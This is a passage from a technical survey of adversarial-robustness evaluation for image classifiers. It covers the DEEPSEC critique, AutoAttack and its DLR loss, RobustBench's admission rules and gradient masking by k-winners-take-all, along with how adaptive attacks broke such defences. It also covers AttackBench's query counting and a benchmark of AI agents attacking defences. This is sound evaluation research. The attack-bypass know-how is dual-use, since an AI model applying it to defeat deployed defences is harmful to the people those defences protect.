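Croce and Hein report that ZO-ADMM usually found an adversarial perturbation but couldn't reduce its norm to 12 within 5,000 queries. A perturbation of norm 12.1 counts as a failure, just like one of norm 100. The median norm for each model, or results with more queries, would have shown how close ZO-ADMM came to the threshold. Some of its weakness may also come from the adaptation, although Croce and Hein's tuning makes this less likely.

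Square Attack is also no substitute for a white-box attack. On eleven of the twelve models, it left robust accuracy 8 to 23 points higher than 100 steps of ℓ1-Auto-PGD did. It was stronger on the twelfth, from Xiao and colleagues, where it left 20.2% against 41.4% for ℓ1-Auto-PGD. Even the Pointwise Attack beat ℓ1-Auto-PGD on that model, leaving 36.2%. An attack built for the wrong norm can still expose masked gradients, because any adversarial example it finds counts, but its failures are very weak evidence of robustness.

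### Putting attacks on the same scale

The most reliable way to adapt an attack to a new norm is to redesign its step and projection, as Croce and Hein did for Square Attack. This takes work and effectively creates a new attack, so a poor result may reflect the redesign rather than the original idea. That risk is greatest when the people adapting the attack are also proposing a competing one.

A minimum-norm attack can be used unchanged if it minimises the norm in question, but counting its successes at a budget ε in that norm is misleading if it minimised another one. In the linear example, the dual-norm formula gives (0.12, 0.16) as the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the boundary. Its ℓ1 norm is 0.28, so it would count as a failure at an ℓ1 budget of 0.25, although (0, 0.25) reaches the boundary within that budget.

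Other comparisons leave the attacks alone and convert the budget. The usual conversion uses √d. A perturbation that moves all d coordinates by ε has an ℓ2 norm of ε√d, so 8/255 under ℓ∞ becomes 1.74 under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10. One can also choose the ℓ2 ball with the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball, or the largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside it. Ignoring the box, the results for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 are:

| Conversion | ℓ2 budget | ℓ1 budget |
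|---|---|---|
| Largest ball inside the ℓ∞ ball | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Ball of the same volume | 0.84 | 35.5 |
| Smallest ball containing the ℓ∞ ball | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| Usual budget on CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 12 |

The conversions differ by a factor of 55 under ℓ2 and more than 3,000 under ℓ1, and none of them gives the usual budget. They also depend on image size. The √d rule converts 8/255 to 1.74 for a 32×32 colour image but to 12.2 for a 224×224 one.

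The choice of ℓ2 budget can decide which attack looks stronger, even if the attacks themselves stay the same. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, an ideal ℓ2 attack must do at least as well as an ideal ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, because it can use every perturbation allowed to the ℓ∞ attack and many others. At 0.5, it no longer has this advantage and could easily do worse.

The inner and outer balls support strict conclusions about a model. A model that withstands every ℓ2 perturbation up to 1.74 must also withstand every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 8/255. Withstanding every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 8/255, however, guarantees ℓ2 robustness only up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget. Matching volumes guarantees nothing in either direction and seems to have little advantage beyond producing a single number.

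The simplest remaining option is to report each norm separately, with its own budget and with attacks built for it. This gives no overall ranking across norms, but such a ranking would depend mostly on an arbitrary conversion between them.

### What counts as breaking a defence

Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack paper should test a defence under the threat model its developers stated, including the norm. For example, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 0.1 doesn't break a defence whose developers claim only ℓ2 robustness, unless the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is also within the claimed limit. Carlini and colleagues still consider attacks outside the stated threat model worth publishing, since they may show that the defence has limited practical use.

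By this rule, the ℓ1 results count against AVG, because Maini and colleagues had claimed ℓ1 robustness for it. They do not count as breaking Engstrom and colleagues' network in the table, which was trained for ℓ∞ robustness and has no reported ℓ1 figure listed by Croce and Hein.

Exceeding the stated perturbation budget makes an evaluation unfair, just as changing the norm does. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* describes attack code that let perturbations reach 160/255 under a nominal ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. With the bound enforced, the defence kept some of its robustness.

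### DEEPSEC and the average attacker

*DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019), a software platform presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, was an early attempt to compare many attacks and defences on one scale. It ran attacks built for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0 against a range of defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and summarised each defence by its average accuracy over all the attacks. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, called the results "fundamentally flawed and misleading".

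One of Carlini's objections is that DEEPSEC averages robustness across attacks that use different norms. About 50% of the average came from ℓ∞ attacks, 45% from ℓ2 attacks and 5% from ℓ0 attacks. An average robustness of 60% therefore describes an attacker who picks a norm at random with those probabilities, then picks a random attack for that norm, and fails 60% of the time. No real attacker would choose attacks this way. The weights depend only on how many attacks of each kind DEEPSEC included, so adding a few more ℓ0 attacks would change every defence's score.

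Averaging is wrong even within a single norm, because an attacker can try several attacks on an input and needs only one to work. Suppose three attacks, A, B and C, have the same norm and budget, and each runs on five images against two defences:

| | Attacks that fool defence P | Attacks that fool defence Q |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | A | A, B, C |
| Image 2 | A | A, B, C |
| Image 3 | B | none |
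| Image 4 | B | none |
| Image 5 | C | none |
| Average robust accuracy over the attacks | 67% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy under the best single attack | 60% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy in the worst case per image | 0% | 60% |

P has the higher average, yet an attacker who tries all three attacks fools it on every image. Choosing the best single attack doesn't reveal the difference either. Only the per-image worst case does, because it counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Carlini and colleagues recommend this measure. Useless attacks also can't distort it. Adding a fourth attack that always fails would raise the averages to 75% and 70% but leave the last row unchanged.

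Real attacks can produce the same reversal. Croce and Hein's ℓ1 study includes results for five attacks other than their own (EAD, ALMA, SLIDE, B&B and Pointwise). On the model from Xiao and colleagues, which has masked gradients, these attacks left between 22.5% and 75.0% robust accuracy, with an average of 45.5%. On the model from Rice and colleagues, the average was 37.8%. The model with masked gradients is therefore more robust judged by averages, but less robust in the worst case per image, where its robust accuracy is 20.2%, compared with 23.7% for the model from Rice and colleagues.

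The worst case per image can also combine norms if the claim covers several at once, as it did for AVG. Adding attacks can only lower this worst-case result, so two defences must face the same attacks, or at least equally thorough ones.

### Attacks that never met the defence

Carlini's most serious charge is that DEEPSEC generated its adversarial examples on an undefended model. According to the instructions Ling and colleagues published with their code, the user trains an undefended model, runs every attack on it and saves the resulting images, then trains the defended models and tests them on those images. No attack computes a gradient of the defended model or even queries it. The experiment therefore measures whether adversarial examples transfer from one model to another, which is much easier to prevent than a direct attack.

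In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*, a discussion on the project's GitHub page, Carlini (2019) compared this to a computer that stores the bytes of each number in a new order. Existing malware would fail on it, but only because nobody had yet written malware for it.

Transfer also undermined DEEPSEC's comparison of attacks. LLC takes a single step towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and ILLC takes many such steps. When DEEPSEC measured their success against a network with PGD adversarial training, it counted only the images on which each attack had already fooled the undefended model. That was 134 of 1,000 images for LLC and all 1,000 for ILLC. The reported success rates of 39% for LLC and 16.3% for ILLC make the simpler attack look better, but LLC fooled both models on about 52 images and ILLC on 163.

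Several other charges concern the budgets and the statistics:

- DEEPSEC used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, three and six times the usual size. Some of its other tests went as high as 0.6, which is enough to turn any image grey.
- On MNIST, one attack did worse with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, although every perturbation allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.6.
- DEEPSEC applied defences outside their stated threat models. For example, it tested PGD adversarial training, which aims at ℓ∞ robustness, against attacks under other norms.
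- The results had no error bars. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version of FGSM 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If two attacks both vary that much, a gap of less than about 19 points between single runs could be chance.

Carlini also found faults in all five implementations he checked, including a version of FGSM that succeeded on 30.4% of MNIST images where his own succeeded on 66%. Such faults can make an attack look weaker or stronger than it is, and they also occur outside DEEPSEC. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), correcting one line of evaluation code reduced the robust accuracy of a later defence, SABRE, to 0%.

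### The reply

DEEPSEC's developers replied on GitHub that their paper had stated its assumption of "non-adaptive and white-box" attackers, who know the target model completely but don't know about any defence. They argued that adaptive attacks might be a separate line of research, because such attacks depend heavily on the attacker's skill and nobody can prove that a given one is the best. They added that users could run DEEPSEC's attacks on most defended models by swapping in the defended model's file. They agreed, when discussing averaging, that security is a worst-case guarantee.

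DEEPSEC's developers are right that no adaptive attack is provably the best, but this doesn't justify testing only transfer attacks. Running unmodified PGD on the defended model itself is an intermediate test, much simpler than a fully adaptive attack. It requires no special skill, and it is what most readers would expect "white-box" to mean. The developers say that DEEPSEC's code could do this for most of the defences.

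Carlini replied that a GitHub thread wouldn't settle the two sides' fundamental disagreement about security evaluations, and asked instead for narrower wording. For example, he wanted the paper's conclusion that most defences could resist some attacks to specify transfer-only attacks. He noted that the wording mattered in practice because a speaker at another security conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that existing defences work in the white-box setting. Carlini accepts that the results are informative about transfer, which seems the right use for them.

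The project's page has no correction and does not mention the critique. The open-source software catalogue ecosyste.ms dates *DEEPSEC*'s last code change to 21 May 2019 and lists 15 open issues.

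## AutoAttack, RobustBench and a defence that hid its gradients

DEEPSEC's attacks never ran on the defended models. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published a year later, runs four attacks directly on each defended model and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. It has become the usual test for image classifiers. AutoAttack is much less likely than a single attack to overestimate a defence's robustness, but it still does so for some defences, often because of gradient masking.

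### Four attacks and nothing to tune

The attacks run in this order:

1. Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with a second loss, explained below, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn for 100 steps each.
3. FAB, the minimum-norm attack that projects onto an approximate decision boundary, also aimed at nine classes for 100 steps each.
4. Square Attack, the random search that uses no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries.

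Each attack runs only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break, so an undefended model is quick to test. Every image that counts as robust has withstood 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries.

The attack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet the limit of nine keeps the computation manageable. Targeting one class at a time also makes the attack stronger. With the second loss, nine targeted runs did better than five untargeted ones on 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet models. On one of these, they lowered robust accuracy from 48.4% to 35.9%.

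AutoAttack uses the same settings for every dataset, model and norm. Croce and Hein wanted to remove the user's judgement from the test because even papers that tried to follow published guidelines had produced poor evaluations. Researchers testing their own defence also have little incentive to look for the step size that breaks it, and with AutoAttack they can't choose a bad one.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

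Let z_i be the model's score for class i and p_i the probability it assigns to that class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇L = −(1 − p_y)·∇z_y + Σ p_i·∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i.

If p_y is almost 1, all the coefficients are almost zero, and the computer may round the whole gradient to zero. PGD with cross-entropy can therefore fail on models with very large scores. The margin has a milder version of the same problem because its size also depends on the scale of the scores.

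Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" is another word for the scores:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score)/(z_(1) − z_(3)).

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by a constant changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, and adding a constant changes neither. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right and is positive only when it is wrong. In this example with four classes, the first class is correct:

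| Scores | Cross-entropy | DLR |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1, 0) | 0.149 | −0.5 |
| (500, 300, 100, 0) | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | −0.5 |
| (3, 5, 1, 0) | 2.149 | 0.5 |

The first two models make the same prediction and, relative to their scale, are equally close to an error. But in ordinary single precision, the second model's cross-entropy gradient is exactly zero.

The targeted version replaces the highest wrong score with the score of the target class t, and needs a different denominator:

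−(z_y − z_t)/(z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2).

With the old denominator, a target in third place would give −(z_(1) − z_(3))/(z_(1) − z_(3)), which is always −1, so its gradient is zero. With the scores (5, 3, 1, 0) and the third class as the target, the new formula gives −4/4.5, or −0.89.

On 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, Auto-PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. Because DLR rarely fails badly, it is a sensible choice for a test run without tuning.

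### How far reported robustness fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, by more than 10 points on 13 models and more than 30 points on 8. For the remaining model, the robust accuracy was 0.03 points higher, but the original evaluation had used 180 restarts of 200 steps. One MNIST defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. AutoAttack also gave lower figures than reported for all nine randomised models, by more than 10 points on seven of them.

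The table shows six CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 or 0.031, which are nearly the same. Each of the four middle columns gives the models' robust accuracy under a single attack run alone.

| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.7% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% | 62.5% |
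| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.3% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% | 68.7% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

On the first two models, which were adversarially trained, the targeted DLR attack alone does almost as well as the full ensemble. Adding the other three attacks lowers robust accuracy by only 0.01 points on the first model and 0.24 on the second. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves FAB out of its tests for this reason. The other attacks are included for models like the last three, on each of which at least one attack fails badly. FAB, for example, failed on every image when used against the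 model from Xiao and colleagues.

### Which models RobustBench admits

Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench leaderboard around AutoAttack. They run the test themselves instead of relying on submitted results, and they exclude three kinds of model on which standard attacks are unreliable:

- Models whose gradient with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere, for example because they round their inputs to a few levels.
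- Models with random components. Their predictions can change between runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy is different.
- Models that solve an optimisation problem for every input, which makes gradients very expensive or inaccurate.

Croce and colleagues argue that such features usually make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They acknowledge that the rules could also exclude a good defence, and say they will lift the restrictions if somebody finds a reliable standard test for these models.

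The leaderboard has one column for robust accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has achieved, including attacks from outside researchers. It ranks models by the second column. In mid-2026, the top model on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list was a large network from Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy without an attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names a different network, MeanSparse, as the most robust because its accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%. A stronger attack reduces that to 73.10%, which puts MeanSparse below the Bartoldson network on the leaderboard. Bunzel counts 98 defended models in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list, none published after 2024.

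MeanSparse is an addition to an existing robust network. It suppresses small variations of the network's internal features around their mean, which also removes gradients that an attacker could use. The stronger attack on it uses backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real network forwards but replaces MeanSparse with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

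RobustBench has four entries that add a component to another entry's network, followed by an attack that takes the component into account:

| Added component and dataset | Original network, best known | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
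| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In every row, the component raises the AutoAttack result but lowers the best known result. Fewer attacks have probably been designed specifically for the original networks, so the small losses may not be real. But the apparent gains of 1 to 5 points came from making AutoAttack less effective.

### How k-winners-take-all misleads a gradient

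Most such defences mask their gradients by accident. Xiao and colleagues did it on purpose in 2020, with an activation function called k-winners-take-all (k-WTA). In each layer, it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero:

φ(u)_j = u_j if u_j is among the k largest entries of u, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a layer produces (0.9, 0.500, 0.499) and k is 2. The next layer receives (0.9, 0.500, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the third value by 0.002, the next layer receives (0.9, 0, 0.501) instead. The gradient at the original image doesn't reflect this jump, because it is computed with the third output fixed at zero. In a network with thousands of outputs across many layers, small changes to the image often cause such jumps.

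*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) plots the margin of a k-WTA network along a random direction. The margin stays roughly constant over a very short distance, jumps to another level, and soon jumps again, although the largest perturbation in the plot changes the input by only 0.1%. The gradient gives only the slope between jumps. If the loss falls by 0.001 over every stretch of length 0.001 and then jumps up by 0.003, the gradient is −1 everywhere except at the jumps. Over ten stretches, however, the loss rises by 0.02, an average slope of +2, so an attack that follows the gradient to increase the loss moves in the wrong direction.

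This model meets all three of RobustBench's conditions because its gradients aren't zero, it has no random parts, and it doesn't solve an optimisation problem. But its gradients are useless over any distance that matters to an attack.

### Eight attacks that disagree

The ℓ1 tests with ε = 12 included a CIFAR-10 network from Xiao and colleagues, which classifies 79.4% of images correctly without an attack. The table gives robust accuracy under a small computational budget and, where available, a larger one.

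| Attack | Small budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| FAB | 78.9% | – |
| ALMA | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| B&B | 72.6% | 59.3% |
| EAD | 44.9% | 34.4% |
| ℓ1-Auto-PGD | 41.4% | 27.2% |
| Pointwise (black-box) | 36.2% | – |
| SLIDE | 33.3% | 22.5% |
| Square (black-box) | 20.2% | – |
| ℓ1-AutoAttack (ensemble) | – | 16.9% |

ALMA leaves this model with 75.0% accuracy under ℓ1 perturbations, far above the 59.7% of the best genuinely robust model in the same tests. Someone who ran only ALMA would have ranked it among the most robust models, but the ensemble reduces its accuracy to 16.9%.

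The attacks also rank very differently here than on a model with useful gradients. On the ℓ2-trained network from Rice and colleagues, ℓ1-Auto-PGD was the strongest of the eight with the small budget and Square Attack was the second weakest. On the network that hides its gradients, Square Attack leads, and SLIDE, with its fixed long steps, beats the more refined ℓ1-Auto-PGD. Long steps may help because they carry an attack over many jumps at once, whereas ℓ1-Auto-PGD shortens its steps as it goes. A ranking on this network mostly measures how little each attack depends on local gradients rather than how well it optimises.

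One masked model can therefore distort an average over many. If attack A leaves robust accuracy 1 point lower than attack B does on nine ordinary models but 30 points higher on a masked one, B looks stronger by 2.1 points on average. B may well be the better choice for testing an unknown defence, but the average gives the wrong answer about which method finds better perturbations when gradients work. Reporting masked models separately avoids the problem.

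### Breaking k-WTA

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defence with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Xiao and colleagues had reported 50.0% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with k-WTA, and 13.1% for a normally trained one. Xiao's evaluation was weak in several ways. Its attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. The only black-box attacks transferred perturbations from a separately trained copy of the network, much as DEEPSEC did. Two of the other attacks minimised the ℓ2 norm, though the budget was in ℓ∞.

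Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then replaced the gradient at a single point with an estimate of the average slope around it. At each step, they sampled 20,000 random perturbations in opposite pairs, δ and −δ, with a standard deviation of 8/255. Averaging over that distance smooths the jumps and leaves the overall trend, the +2 in the example above.

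After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0.16% on the adversarially trained network and 0% on the other. The attack requires evaluations at two million points per image, hundreds of times what AutoAttack needs, so it would be a poor general-purpose test. That much computation is acceptable for an adaptive attack because it has to work on only one defence.

The result also means that k-WTA made adversarial training less effective, since an ordinary network trained this way keeps well over 40% accuracy under attack. k-WTA also hides damaging perturbations from the attack used in training.

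RobustBench's k-WTA entry is a different network, a DenseNet-121, so its figures aren't directly comparable with 0.16%. AutoAttack left it with 18.5% robust accuracy, and Croce and colleagues reduced this to 7.4%, mainly by giving Square Attack 30 restarts.

### Signs that an attack is failing

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues recommended checking that neither more attack steps nor a larger ε raises a defence's robust accuracy. ALMA's results on the ℓ1 network fail the first check and barely pass the second. Using ten times as many steps raised robust accuracy from 74.5% to 75.0%, but lowered it by 3.6 to 12.8 points on the other eleven models in those tests. Increasing ε from 8 to 12 lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 75.0%, compared with a drop from 51.5% to 32.4% on the network from Rice and colleagues. An almost flat robustness curve well below a model's clean accuracy would be odd for a real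 defence, and here the curve is flat just below clean accuracy.

Another sign is a black-box attack that does better than white-box attacks, which have more information. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. On the k-WTA network, the drop was more than 10 points. The warning also appears on the leaderboard's neural ODE entry, but on neither of the CIFAR-10 MeanSparse entries, so its absence is weak reassurance.

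A strong black-box result does not always mean that a defence is broken, either. On the most robust MNIST model in Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 94.0%, while the best single white-box attack reduced it to 94.9%. The model's robust accuracy is mathematically proven to be at least 93.32%, so AutoAttack's estimate of 93.96% can be at most 0.64 points too high. The gradient attacks therefore missed successful perturbations for only a small share of the images.

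*Indicators of Attack Failure*, a 2022 paper by Pintor and others, turns such checks into six automatic tests of an attack's run. They look for:

- gradients that are zero or unavailable;
- predictions or losses that change sharply under tiny random changes to the input;
- an attack that passed through an adversarial example but returned a later, harmless point;
- a loss that was still improving when the attack stopped;
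- an attack that fools a substitute model but not the real one;
- an attack that fails even without a norm bound.

Each result suggests a fix. The second problem calls for smoothing like that of Tramèr and colleagues, while an attack with the third problem only needs to return the best point it found.

The most direct way to check an attack is to run it on a problem known to have a solution. Zimmermann and colleagues devised a test that replaces the last layer of the defended network and trains the new layer so that every input has an adversarial example nearby. If the original attack can't find these examples, its failure against the real defence is not evidence that the defence is robust. Passing the test shows only that the attack works in this artificial case.

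### Defences that AutoAttack overrates

In 2024, a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere seemed robust. It feeds the network noisy copies of each image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, measured 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. The defence's gradients also looked meaningful. When its developers changed a blank image to increase the score for "cat", cat-like features appeared, which also happens with truly robust models.

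Yet the attack used in the original evaluation solved only 60% of cases in Zimmermann's test. Zhang and colleagues found two causes of masking. The random noise makes the loss surface spiky, and a function called CrossMax, which combines the layers, sorts their scores and takes the third highest for each class. They dealt with these one at a time, on 100 test images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
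|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + gradients from a version that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more averaging, more steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

None of these steps was new. The second uses the same idea as BPDA, and the third, expectation over transformation, dates from 2018. Zhang and colleagues needed to know which parts of the defence to bypass, and that knowledge can't be built into a fixed ensemble in advance.

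Zhang and colleagues' own first attempt was wrong in the other direction, because its attack code, mentioned in the previous section, let perturbations grow far beyond the bound. The table comes from the corrected version. They now save the perturbed images and check them with a separate program, which is a good habit for any attack with several stages.

RobustBench's rules would have excluded this defence because it uses random noise. The case therefore casts doubt on papers that cite an AutoAttack result for a model outside those rules, but not on the leaderboard itself.

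Some later evaluations fail for reasons other than gradients. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes defences that give the model extra "dummy" classes. An attack that accepts any wrong class stops once it has pushed the image into a dummy class, because those are the easiest to reach. The defender treats that outcome as harmless, so the attack has succeeded only by its own measure. Better optimisation can't help, because even an image that maximises the loss may not cause an error that matters. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, adds two cases of the more familiar gradient problem: masking caused by certain training settings in TRADES, a form of adversarial training, and incorrect gradients in defences that clean images with a diffusion model.

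### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they chose from leading conferences, although almost all the developers had tested their defences with adaptive attacks of their own. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of this claim with AI agents. An agent receives a paper describing a defence, along with the code, and has to produce adversarial images that defeat the defence. To build the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 suitable ones with code. They were able to run the defences from 46 of these, which gave 51 implementations, and they added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course.

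The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% and 13%. The gap between the two models was much wider on the real defences, which used researchers' code, than on the exercises, which had tidier code. The models might have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, though giving an early agent the relevant attack paper barely improved its results.

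So the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated was already too strong in 2025. Both models are now well behind the best available, and current agents would probably break more defences. But an agent's failure to break a defence is no better evidence of robustness than a researcher's, and different agents will try different attacks, which makes their results hard to compare across defences.

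### The case for a common minimum test

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense", not as the ultimate attack, and their results support this. It would have corrected nearly every evaluation they examined, using a similar amount of compute and requiring no work from the defence's developers. Even on k-WTA, it lowered robust accuracy from the reported 52.4% to 18.5%, enough to show that something was badly wrong.

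RobustBench's developers add that adaptive attacks take a lot of time and, by definition, can't be standardised. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on volunteers to attack the listed defences, and they did so too rarely to keep it up to date. RobustBench's developers therefore treat the standard test and adaptive attacks as complementary, and invite outside attacks partly to stop researchers from tailoring defences to AutoAttack.

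This seems right as long as readers treat low and high scores differently. A low score is conclusive evidence that a defence isn't robust, while the strength of the evidence from a high score depends on the defence. It is good evidence of robustness for an adversarially trained network with an ordinary architecture, because years of stronger attacks have barely lowered the scores of such networks. It is weak evidence for a defence with a new component, at least until somebody has tried to bypass that component.

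The leaderboard also makes it easier to test new attacks. Researchers used to compare them on two well-known models per dataset, and by 2021 the best and second-best attacks on the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues differed by 0.03 points. A gap that small is very weak evidence that one attack is better, and some attacks may have overfitted to those networks. RobustBench offers more than 80 models for download, so developers can check whether an attack's lead holds on other models.

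## AttackBench: the same number of queries for every attack

AttackBench compares attacks by running many of them on the same set of models, whereas RobustBench compares models by running the same set of attacks on each. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) built AttackBench because every new attack seemed to beat its predecessors, but in experiments that used different models, measures of success and amounts of computation. The benchmark gives every attack the same query limit and scores it on the whole robustness curve. It also tests several implementations of most attacks, and two implementations of the same attack often differ more than two good attacks do.

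### Why equal iterations are not equal cost

Papers usually match attacks by their number of iterations, but the work in an iteration varies. DDN and FMN need one forward and one backward pass per iteration, so 1,000 iterations take 2,000 queries. Square Attack needs only a forward pass, while FAB computes gradients for several classes. On AttackBench's undefended CIFAR-10 network under ℓ2, the original FAB code averaged 311 forward and 1,544 backward passes per image. At that rate, 1,000 forward passes would mean about 6,000 queries in total, three times as many as 1,000 iterations of DDN. The Carlini-Wagner attack repeats its whole run for each weight it tries, and restarts multiply the work in the same way.

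The same attack can take different numbers of queries in different software. Cinà and colleagues found versions of FAB and Carlini-Wagner that compute the gradients of two class scores separately and then subtract them. Since ∇(z_a − z_b) = ∇z_a − ∇z_b, one backward pass through the difference would give the same result.

Queries are a better unit than iterations, but they don't fully measure running time. A backward pass usually takes longer than a forward pass, and counting passes leaves out the time spent on projection and bookkeeping. AttackBench therefore also records running time, but doesn't use it in its score.

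### How AttackBench counts

AttackBench doesn't alter an attack's code. It wraps the model in an object that passes predictions and gradients through unchanged and counts each pass. For every image, it does the following:

1. Reset the count to zero, and compute a hash of the image, a short code that lets other researchers check that they used the same one.
2. Run the attack, and store the smallest successful perturbation that it reaches at any point.
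3. After 2,000 queries, answer every forward pass with a correct prediction and every backward pass with a gradient of zero.

The attack's code can then finish without crashing, but it can't make any more progress. Images in the same batch can reach the limit at different times.

Storing the best perturbation matters because many implementations return the last one. If an attack finds a perturbation of norm 0.21 halfway through and finishes with one of norm 0.24, AttackBench records 0.21. This is fair to the underlying method but makes the software look better than it is, since anyone who runs the same code on an ordinary model gets 0.24.

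The 2,000 queries are a maximum, and some attacks use far fewer. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, targeted Auto-PGD averaged 1,113 queries, while FMN used all 2,000. Using fewer queries does not raise an attack's score.

### The search over ε

AttackBench measures the smallest perturbation for each image, but a fixed-budget attack such as Auto-PGD needs ε to be set in advance. Cinà and colleagues therefore run it ten times per image with different values of ε. They start at 1/255 for ℓ∞, 1 for ℓ2, 10 for ℓ1 and 100 for ℓ0. They double ε after a failure and halve it after a success. Once they have both a failure and a success, they use the remaining runs for bisection.

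Suppose that an ℓ∞ attack succeeds on some image whenever ε is at least 5.3/255:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε × 255 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.25 | 5.375 | 5.3125 |
| Success | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

The search ends at 5.3125/255, very close to the true threshold. It is less precise when the threshold is far from the starting value. For an image that needs 50/255, the search takes seven runs to bracket the threshold between 32/255 and 64/255, and the last three can only narrow that interval to a width of 4/255.

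The main disadvantage is that all ten runs share the 2,000 queries. Each run starts from scratch and gets about 200 queries, enough for 100 gradient steps, whereas a minimum-norm attack can take 1,000 steps that build on one another. However, Auto-PGD also runs for 100 steps in AutoAttack, so these runs aren't unusually short for it. An unlucky failure can also make the search miss a smaller value that works. If the attack had failed at 5.5/255 in run 7, the remaining runs would all have used larger values.

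The search also takes extra time in most software. After the first run, each image in a batch may need a different ε, and AdvLib is the only library in the benchmark whose fixed-budget attacks support this. On ImageNet under ℓ1, the original Auto-PGD code made fewer queries than a minimum-norm attack with a nearly equal score, but took three times as long.

### From the curve to a score

AttackBench summarises each attack by the area under the robustness curve that it produces:

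AUREC_a = ∫ ρ_a(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε₀.

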